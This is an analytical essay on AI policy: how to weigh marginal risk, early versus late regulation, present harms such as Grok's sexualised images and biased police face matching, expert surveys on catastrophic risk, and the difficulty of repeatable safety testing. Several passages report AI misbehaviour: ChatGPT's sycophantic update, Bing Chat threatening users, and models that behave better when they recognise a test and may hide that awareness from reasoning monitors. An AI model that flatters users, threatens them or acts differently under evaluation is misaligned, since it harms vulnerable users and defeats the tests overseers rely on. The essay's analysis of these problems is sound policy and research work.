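Asking how much risk a model adds, compared with the risk without it, keeps people from blaming AI for dangers that would exist anyway. But the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose the original risk is 1% and each of ten releases adds 0.1 percentage points. If regulators compare each model only with its predecessor, every increase will look minor, although together they double the risk. A developer can also say that its model adds almost nothing because a competitor's is already available, and the competitor can say the same. A fair test therefore needs someone to choose a fixed baseline.

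In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed an AI safety bill that year.

Casper and colleagues reply that this bar can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies decide what to disclose, and after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers commonly discourage employees from writing down dangers because the documents could later hurt the company in court. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart shortly after launch in 1986.

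They therefore divide regulation into two types. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, such as by forbidding certain uses. Process regulation governs how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models, give independent assessors access and report incidents. They argue that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because process rules add to what officials know.

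Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's, and point out that five of the seventeen researchers had commercial affiliations that their article did not disclose. Some affiliations were missing, according to a later note that did not list them. Readers should know about such interests, but someone with a commercial interest can still be right about how much evidence a ban requires.

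Their point about access is harder to answer. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines rigorous evidence as the product of transparent, replicable and sound methods. METR's most informative findings about Anthropic do not meet that definition, because the company redacted them and no outsider can replicate them. Bommasani also found no established process for forming scientific consensus on AI policy, though he wrote before the United Nations set up its panel.

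The two camps are closer on process rules than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also call for "evidence-seeking policies", and Bommasani's group wanted incident reporting but did not say what role regulators should play in it. However, more paperwork does not guarantee more understanding. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US agencies, discusses "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

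### A worked decision

A simple calculation brings out what divides this case from the case for speed. Suppose an early rule costs 10 and the possible harm is 1,000. If the danger is real, acting early averts half the harm, or 500, and acting late averts a tenth, or 100. The early rule's advantage is then 400, so, leaving aside what the late rule costs, early action pays when

*p* × 400 > 10, or *p* > 2.5%

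where *p* is, as before, the probability that the danger is real.

That assumes the early rule is the right one. Let *g* be the probability that it is, and suppose that a wrong rule averts nothing. If officials can replace a wrong rule in time, they still avert the 100 that late action would have averted, and early action is worthwhile when *p* × 400*g* > 10. If the wrong rule becomes entrenched and blocks the later one, they fail to avert that 100, and the condition becomes *p* × (500*g* − 100) > 10.

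| Chance that the early rule is right | Early action pays above this *p* if officials can replace a wrong rule | Early action pays above this *p* if a wrong rule blocks the later one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 12.5% | Never |

Entrenchment hardly matters when a rule has a good chance of being right, but it decides whether to act early when that chance is poor. A review date or an easy amendment procedure can therefore be worth more than another year of drafting. The case for acting early is weaker still if a wrong rule adds to the harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear restrictions on open models would by weakening defenders. If an entrenched wrong rule added 100 to the harm, an early rule with an even chance of being right would be worthwhile only above 10%, and one with a chance of a third or less would never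 be worthwhile.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing policy on a probability threshold. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record and no precise model, so estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 10%, they will still disagree about whether the risk exceeds a threshold of 2.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecaster is right.

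A process rule comes close to that description. Suppose a duty to report incidents costs 2 and helps officials learn what to look for, so that a later rule averts 200 in harm instead of 100. Suppose also that the danger has a 5% probability, and that an early substantive rule costs 10, has an even chance of being right, and would block its successor if wrong. Waiting is then worth 5 on average (5% of 100), the early substantive rule 2.5 (5% of 250, minus 10), and the reporting duty followed by a later rule 8 (5% of 200, minus 2). The early substantive rule is worth more than the reporting duty only if the danger's probability exceeds 16%, or about 2.7% if officials are certain that they have the right rule.

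## The case for dealing with present harms first

The calculations for acting early or late depend on *p*, the probability that a danger is real. For harms that have already happened, *p* is 1, so no forecast is needed. Many AI ethics researchers, human rights groups and people who work with victims think governments and companies should deal with these harms first, such as sexual deepfakes, fraud with cloned voices, discriminatory decisions, surveillance, and chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions.

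Hanna and Bender, two critics of the AI industry, argued in a 2023 *Scientific American* article that good policy would "keep the focus on not using this technology to hurt people". Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes a moral version of the argument, which Belshaw reprints in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She says that if society waits for a threat that also endangers the most privileged person in the world, it implies that threats to marginalised people don't matter until then.

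Bender also distrusts the companies' motives. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her calling their warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", which she says draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers. The AI-assisted surge in security fixes to Firefox makes "unsubstantiated" hard to defend, but even true warnings can take up attention that other problems need.

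A more practical version of this argument came out of a February 2026 meeting held by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, and the Centre for Communication Governance. Tewari and Hickok (2026), in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, report that participants worried about "definitional paralysis". In prominent technology and policy circles, "AI safety" often means extreme, long-term risks, but for many participants, particularly those from the Global South, it meant first of all biased outputs, discrimination and misinformation. People broadly agreed on goals such as transparency but not on which harms to put first. The proposed remedy was to work together on harms that communities already face, without waiting for agreement on concepts. The organisers' summary doesn't give the number of participants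 who held each view, so it is evidence that some people hold this view but not that most people in the field do.

### Sexual images made with Grok

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing by its chatbot, Grok, to his social network X. Users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs, including children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

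The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, including 101 of children. Scaling up from the sample gives about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. Because the sample had only 101 images of children, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. The group's definition of "sexualised" also includes people in underwear or swimwear and does not depend on consent. Musk's statement that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok therefore does not contradict the estimate.

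A safeguard was available, since the biggest AI companies typically put strict limits on editing images of people, as Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that its tools could produce illegal images. According to former employees, xAI loosened its limits on sexual material because Musk was pressing to make Grok more popular. After the outcry, X restricted image generation to paying users, which cut the number of images significantly, and later barred requests to Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing.

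Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same period of December. Publicity from the scandal may explain part of the increase, but the increase fits the two-company game described earlier.

Existing law already covered this harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission was still investigating in December 2026, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are a better answer than vigorous enforcement of the old ones. On this evidence she has a point, so the case does not show that an urgent harm requires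 a new common standard.

### Biased face searches by British police

British police use facial recognition to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned test that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the chiefs' council then raised the confidence threshold, the score a face must reach before the system offers it as a possible match. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision a month later.

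Out of every 1,000 searches, then, the safeguard removed possible matches from 420. Nobody can tell from the percentages how many of those 420 would have led to the right person, so the loss to the police is unknown. The harm from reversing the safeguard is also uncertain. A later test found that, at certain settings, the system wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, and the Home Office says trained officers review every result, but nobody knows how many innocent people the police questioned. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says has no statistically significant bias.

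The police chiefs did not dispute that bias was bad or that the test had measured it, but they gave priority to something else. Joint work on an agreed harm, as the participants in February proposed, might not have changed their priorities unless someone outside the police could insist on the higher threshold. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, could not do so because it learned of the bias only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

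### Chatbots and users in distress

In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Staff had discussed this risk for some time, but OpenAI acknowledged that its pre-release checks did not test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company's other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

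That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's chief executive as saying that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since people who are already ill use it too. They may also include false alarms, some of which OpenAI accepts in order to miss fewer real cases.

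The model's rapid improvement is better evidence that OpenAI could have done more earlier. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, and the updated version did so 92% of the time. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined the desired behaviour, and the clinicians who graded some of the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, a gain of that size within three months suggests that the main obstacle was not technical. OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models only with this update.

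### Do extreme risks crowd out present ones?

Critics such as Bender claim that talk of extinction makes people neglect harms like these. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on public opinion in three online experiments in 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial, except for a control group, which saw none. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

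Participants who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

One result did point towards distraction. In May, the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.051). In June, the same headlines raised the ratings by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the June effect, so a drop as large as May's looks unlikely, at least among Americans.

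*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the study's result when it says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants read a handful of headlines rather than years of news coverage, and they did not have to divide a research budget or decide which bill a parliament should debate first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

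There is much less evidence about institutions. Britain hosted a summit on AI safety in November 2023, during a prominent debate about existential risk, and has since required platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours. So attention to extreme risks did not prevent a law on a present harm, though it may have delayed one.

The three cases above show no sign that worry about extinction displaced a safeguard. xAI wanted more users, the police wanted more leads, and OpenAI trusted encouraging results. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team, whose job included stopping users from building cyberweapons, had two or three people, while rivals' teams had dozens. The company seems to have neglected both kinds of risk.

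### Shared tools and scarce inspectors

People who fear extreme risks often reply that the same measures address both those risks and present harms. Participants at the February meeting asked for outside testing and shared incident reporting, and Casper and colleagues want both for frontier models. If reporting known faults had been mandatory, the data protection regulator could have learned about those in the police system a year earlier. An outside tester could have examined Grok even though X left it out of its own reports.

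*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's AI can make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing present harms also reduces those risks, but the paper does not estimate by how much.

Liability also applies to both present harms and possible catastrophes, though it works less well for catastrophes. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want app stores, payment providers and web hosts to be liable if they fail to prevent sexual deepfakes. The threat of damages works well when a company can afford to pay them. But suppose a company worth 10 billion euros runs a 1% risk of causing 1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is 10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only 100 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Somebody therefore has to check systems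 that could cause harm on that scale before they are released.

The two concerns compete where a rule or an inspector can cover only one of them. Rules that apply only to the most expensive models would miss the police's face-matching system and most nudification sites, while a 48-hour deadline for removing images would not help against a cyberattack that is over in an hour. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That is about one in six of the women, but most of them were counted as "associated with" it rather than depicted in it. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while 22 members appeared on pages that linked their biography or portrait to a nudification tool. Most of this harm occurs on small, often offshore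 sites, which the strictest EU platform duties do not cover.

Expertise is also hard to share. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for its mental health work, and few of them could also judge whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. A government that can afford only one new testing team has to choose which kind of harm to test for. It can't decide on certainty alone, because a small chance of a vast loss can matter more than a harm known to exist.

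Regulators already make such choices among present harms. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British communications regulator opened its case over Grok on 12 January and had not issued even provisional findings by 14 October. By then it had narrowed the case to illegal content so that it could move faster. After X fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom stopped investigating whether the company had breached its separate duties to protect children from harmful content, and made no finding on the matter.

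## How far researchers agree about the risks

Researchers have surveyed thousands of people about which AI harms are most serious. Specialists largely support the same broad precautions, but they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and which risk deserves attention first.

### The Delphi study

The most detailed comparison of AI risks comes from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

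The study covered 24 risks, from biased decisions to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk they knew well, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks ("pragmatic mitigations").

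"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. It was at least 5% for all 24.

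| Risk | Business as usual (95% range) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own actions. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. The ranges show how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, but individual experts differed from one another by much more.

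The counts of 18 and five could easily have been different. False information, one of the 18, had an average of 12.8% and a range of 8.9% to 18.1%, so another panel might well have put it below 10%. The five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations were at 11% or 12%. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a point of comparison. They also described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities suggests that experts think mitigations can reduce the risk, but it doesn't show which ones a government should choose.

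The definition of catastrophe also covers very different events. Americans reported nearly 21 billion dollars in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five years of such losses would exceed 100 billion dollars without anyone dying, though only losses caused by AI would count. One expert might have been thinking of losses like these and another of a pandemic, and both could have answered 20%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm.

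#### Why the 18 probabilities do not add up

Adding the 18 probabilities would give at least 180%, which is impossible. The chance that at least one catastrophe happens depends on how the risks are connected. Suppose each has a probability of exactly 10%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

If all 18 always happen together or not at all, it is only 10%.

The risks in the study are not independent. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, that event could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". A race between developers could make several other catastrophes more likely at once. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and the averages for each risk come from different groups of experts. For example, only 34 experts considered themselves qualified to rate environmental harm, compared with 163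 for the lack of transparency in AI systems.

#### Where the panel agreed

Experts agreed most about who should act. On a five-point scale of responsibility, developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. "Governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies, received a median of 4 or 5 for most of them. The panel considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but gave them moderate responsibility at most. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, which are a better place to intervene than millions of individual users.

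Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts came within one point of the median and most of them chose the median itself. The panel reached consensus in 81% of cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

The panel agreed much less about priorities. Each expert could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, about half the leading risk's share. Some of this spread arises because the list's categories overlap, which divides the votes of people with similar worries. Even so, a government that put weapons and cyberattacks first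 could not cite a majority of these experts in support.

Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better evidence could settle from those it will not. Who is exposed to a risk is largely a factual question, but whether a company that rents out computing power should be held responsible for harm caused by its customers' AI agents is largely a question of values. Most experts expected substantial harm but "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks such as misalignment (AI acting against human goals) that have no historical record.

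### Specialists, researchers and forecasters

Members of the Delphi panel needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk. They know the subject well, but many may have entered the field because they were already worried. The people with the strongest concerns also had the most reason to answer. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form.

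Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, audience members put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average. When Grace and colleagues put a very similar question to AI researchers in 2023, the average was 16.2% and the median 5%. The slight change in wording and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but people who chose to attend an event about extinction from AI are not a random sample.

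The Delphi panel was also geographically unbalanced. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% came from Europe and North America. Only three came from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa, too few to show whether experts in those regions share the priorities that many participants from the Global South described at the February 2026 meeting.

A much larger survey reached researchers who do not specialise in risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. Asked for the "one thing" that worried them most, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). In response to a separate question, 87% said that the benefits of AI outweighed or equalled the risks.

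O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The figures only partly support this conclusion. O'Donovan and colleagues put worries about "alignment and control" in a separate category, with another 4%. The category for malicious use does not distinguish researchers who most fear spam from those who most fear a biological weapon. The researchers answered the survey in June and July 2024, long before the surge in security fixes to Firefox, so their worries may have changed.

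The low response rate is another reason for caution. The team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7.6% started the survey and 4.3% are included in the final results. Nobody knows whether the people who didn't respond would have been more or less worried. The survey was only in English, and 17% of respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries.

#### Is it 3% or 5%?

In the 2023 survey, the typical researcher gave extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance. In the later survey, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. These results are compatible, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. The 97% who didn't name existential risk as their main worry may still think extinction is possible.

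A survey's wording can also affect who responds. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions took an "existential-risk" perspective. Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses, or roughly one in seven. If sceptics like Dietterich were especially likely to refuse, the published risk estimates are too high.

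The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they asked about extinction-like outcomes in four ways, with three versions producing a median of 5% and the fourth 10%. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on a single phrase. It does not answer Dietterich's objection, though, because all four versions went to people who had agreed to answer that sort of question.

#### What forecasters expect

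Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people who have predicted past events unusually well. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned specialists and superforecasters using two definitions of disaster, one much easier to meet than the Delphi study's and one much harder.

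| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (average) |
| Institute's experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2050 | 70% (median) |
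| Institute's experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, if AI advances rapidly | 2030 | 1% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |

These answers conflict less than they seem to. A disaster that kills 10% of humanity would kill more than 800 million people, over 800 times as many as the million in the Delphi study, so it should be far less likely. The superforecasters were also slightly more pessimistic than the experts about the smaller disaster, so experts are not always the more pessimistic group. However, "the experts' probability of an AI catastrophe" could be almost any number from 1% to 70% unless the catastrophe and the time frame are specified.

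A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. A panel's average forecast can be 5% because everyone says 5%, or because half the members say 0.1% and half say 9.9%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the institute's panel, attributes about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

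In the institute's 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into action before a larger one could happen. The Delphi experts disagreed about a more basic question, whether AI could plausibly come into conflict with human goals. Some argued that this is implausible because current AI systems have no goals of their own. Others replied that researchers have already demonstrated deceptive behaviour in AI systems and that few developers have adopted adequate controls.

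Experiments could help resolve the second dispute, but the first may last much longer because it depends on how politicians would react to an event that has not happened. The first dispute also affects the timing of rules, since someone who expects a useful warning has less reason to accept a burdensome rule now.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is an attempt to write a text that researchers can accept together, whereas surveys collect their separate opinions. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from government AI safety institutes. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) states that contributors gave their own views and did not necessarily speak for their employers. Their participation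 therefore does not show that OpenAI or the Chinese government agreed to the text.

A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas. All participants could comment in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds to bring out points of broad agreement. The account records no vote or count of objections, so an outsider cannot tell which points everyone supported and which some people merely tolerated.

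The participants agreed that researchers should work on ways to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control those systems after release. The text does not cover research on policy or address questions such as whether governments should license AI developers or who should pay for harm. It lists risk thresholds and technical "red lines" among the things researchers still need to develop, so the participants agreed that such limits would be useful but not on what they should be.

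The organisers held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. The revised text adds a fourth area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because incidents had increased and prevention alone had not been enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires. These principles go beyond a research agenda, towards advice on how companies should work. Policy research remained outside the main text, and shared risk thresholds were still listed as something to develop.

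Rival companies and countries have an obvious reason to support a text like *The Singapore Consensus*, which compares safety research to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. Agreeing to study a problem costs a company very little, but a rule that delayed its next model would cost it a great deal, so its support for the research is weak evidence that it would support the rule.

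Bommasani points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a better model for forming scientific consensus. Governments and other organisations nominate its experts, outsiders review each report several times, and the authors discuss their differences instead of voting. When they cannot agree, they use standard terms for different degrees of likelihood and may describe competing interpretations, and the IPCC attaches comments from dissenters. Bringing together people who rarely write anything jointly was an achievement of the Singapore meetings, but a version of their text that included dissent would be much stronger evidence of what researchers believe.

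These exercises also involved some of the same people. Russell took part in a 2023 survey of experts on AI governance and later helped to plan the Singapore text. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, appears on the lists for both and co-wrote the Delphi study. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it means the three documents should not count as three separate confirmations.

### Agreeing on a practice and agreeing on a limit

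*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported the highest levels of agreement of these surveys. The researchers invited 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. The survey asked how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the companies should do. Seven practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits, each had 98% agreement. A majority supported every practice but one.

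Some of this agreement is surely real. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement, and respondents from the companies were, on average, more supportive than the academics. But Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements increased agreement. One popular statement was that companies should pause development if "sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Someone who would pause at the first sign that a model can write malicious software can agree with this, and so can someone who would wait until it could bring down a power grid. The survey had no question about how dangerous is "sufficiently dangerous", which is where these two people disagree.

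Support was weaker for some practices that would restrict a company more directly. On a scale from −2 to 2, "appropriate safety restrictions" scored 1.8, while telling the relevant state authority before releasing a powerful model scored 0.9. Avoiding the release of models much more capable than any existing one scored 0.6.

The choice of experts probably affected the results too. Schuett and colleagues invited leading specialists in AI safety and governance, and they admit they were likely to favour people they already knew. The survey shows what that community thought in spring 2023, but not how an engineer at a small company or an aviation safety inspector would have answered.

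In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about 98 statements on thresholds, the points at which a developer should have to take further precautions. They invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 and 166 responded, although many skipped questions. Respondents strongly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold, and that governments should be able to enforce thresholds. They firmly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone, and also opposed letting governments do so alone.

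Few people will oppose a "justified" and "verifiable" threshold if it has no number in it, but the researchers were divided about almost everything needed to write an actual one. They disagreed about how to justify a threshold, how many levels there should be, and what role training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model, should play. Training compute is easy to measure, but developers can find ways around a limit based on it. The researchers widely agreed that it should not decide by itself whether a risk is unacceptable.

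Employers may also influence opinions on this point. On the same scale from −2 to 2, participants outside the private sector gave an average rating of 0.79 to using a compute threshold to identify systems for closer examination, while those inside it gave −0.17. The two groups also took opposite sides on separate thresholds for open-weight models. Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, so the averages for that group come from few people. The sample was also mostly Western, with about two-thirds of participants living in the United States, Britain, France or Canada.

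Both groups did agree that the weaknesses of existing tests make it hard to set a threshold for what a model can do, or to tell when a model has crossed it. People outside the private sector felt more strongly about this.

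## Whether AI safety can be measured well enough to set a standard

Weak tests are a problem for any technical standard that sets a limit, not only for advanced AI thresholds. Suppose a standard allows one failure in a thousand uses. If a laboratory in Paris passes a system and one in Seoul fails it, the manufacturer can use the Paris certificate, and a regulator cannot tell whether the system is unsafe or the Seoul laboratory was unlucky. Bisconti and Galisai therefore treat repeatability as a basic assumption of standardisation, meaning that independent parties must be able to apply a method and get consistent results. This is hard with AI for several reasons, only some of which more testing would remove.

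### Why two laboratories can get different results

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question safely once and unsafely the next time. Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but answers still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document is the first agreed guidance from NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. A laboratory can remove more of the variation by fixing the software, the hardware and the starting point of the random number generator. But Bisconti and Galisai note that customers often use the product under different conditions.

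Two laboratories may also be testing different versions of a model under the same name. A company that hosts a model may compress it to save money or limit how much text it can take in, and NAAIMES warns that such versions can differ materially in capability. Developers also update their models. A certificate issued for GPT-4o before the update that made it sycophantic would have been poor evidence about the updated version.

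A model's score also depends on how the laboratory counts successes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. It scores 10% if the laboratory counts single attempts, and about 65% if one success in ten attempts is enough (1 − 0.9^10). A company that wants to know how often the model does its job would find the first score more relevant, but the second better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

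Safety also depends on where an AI system is used. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a system for predicting equipment failures has little direct effect. The danger depends on how maintenance staff respond to its warnings, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

The hardest problem is that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Imagine a model that never fails when it recognises a test and fails 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of the laboratory's tests, the laboratory will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the real one. Running more trials would not correct this error. Laboratories can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but NAAIMES cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it there, and researchers are still working out how to measure such unwritten awareness.

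### What a clean test proves

Even a model that behaves the same in tests and in ordinary use can pass by luck. Suppose a system goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its real failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^300. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The real rate could be zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate of nearly 1%, or almost 10,000 failures in a million uses. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure, so a bound ten times lower requires ten times as many trials.

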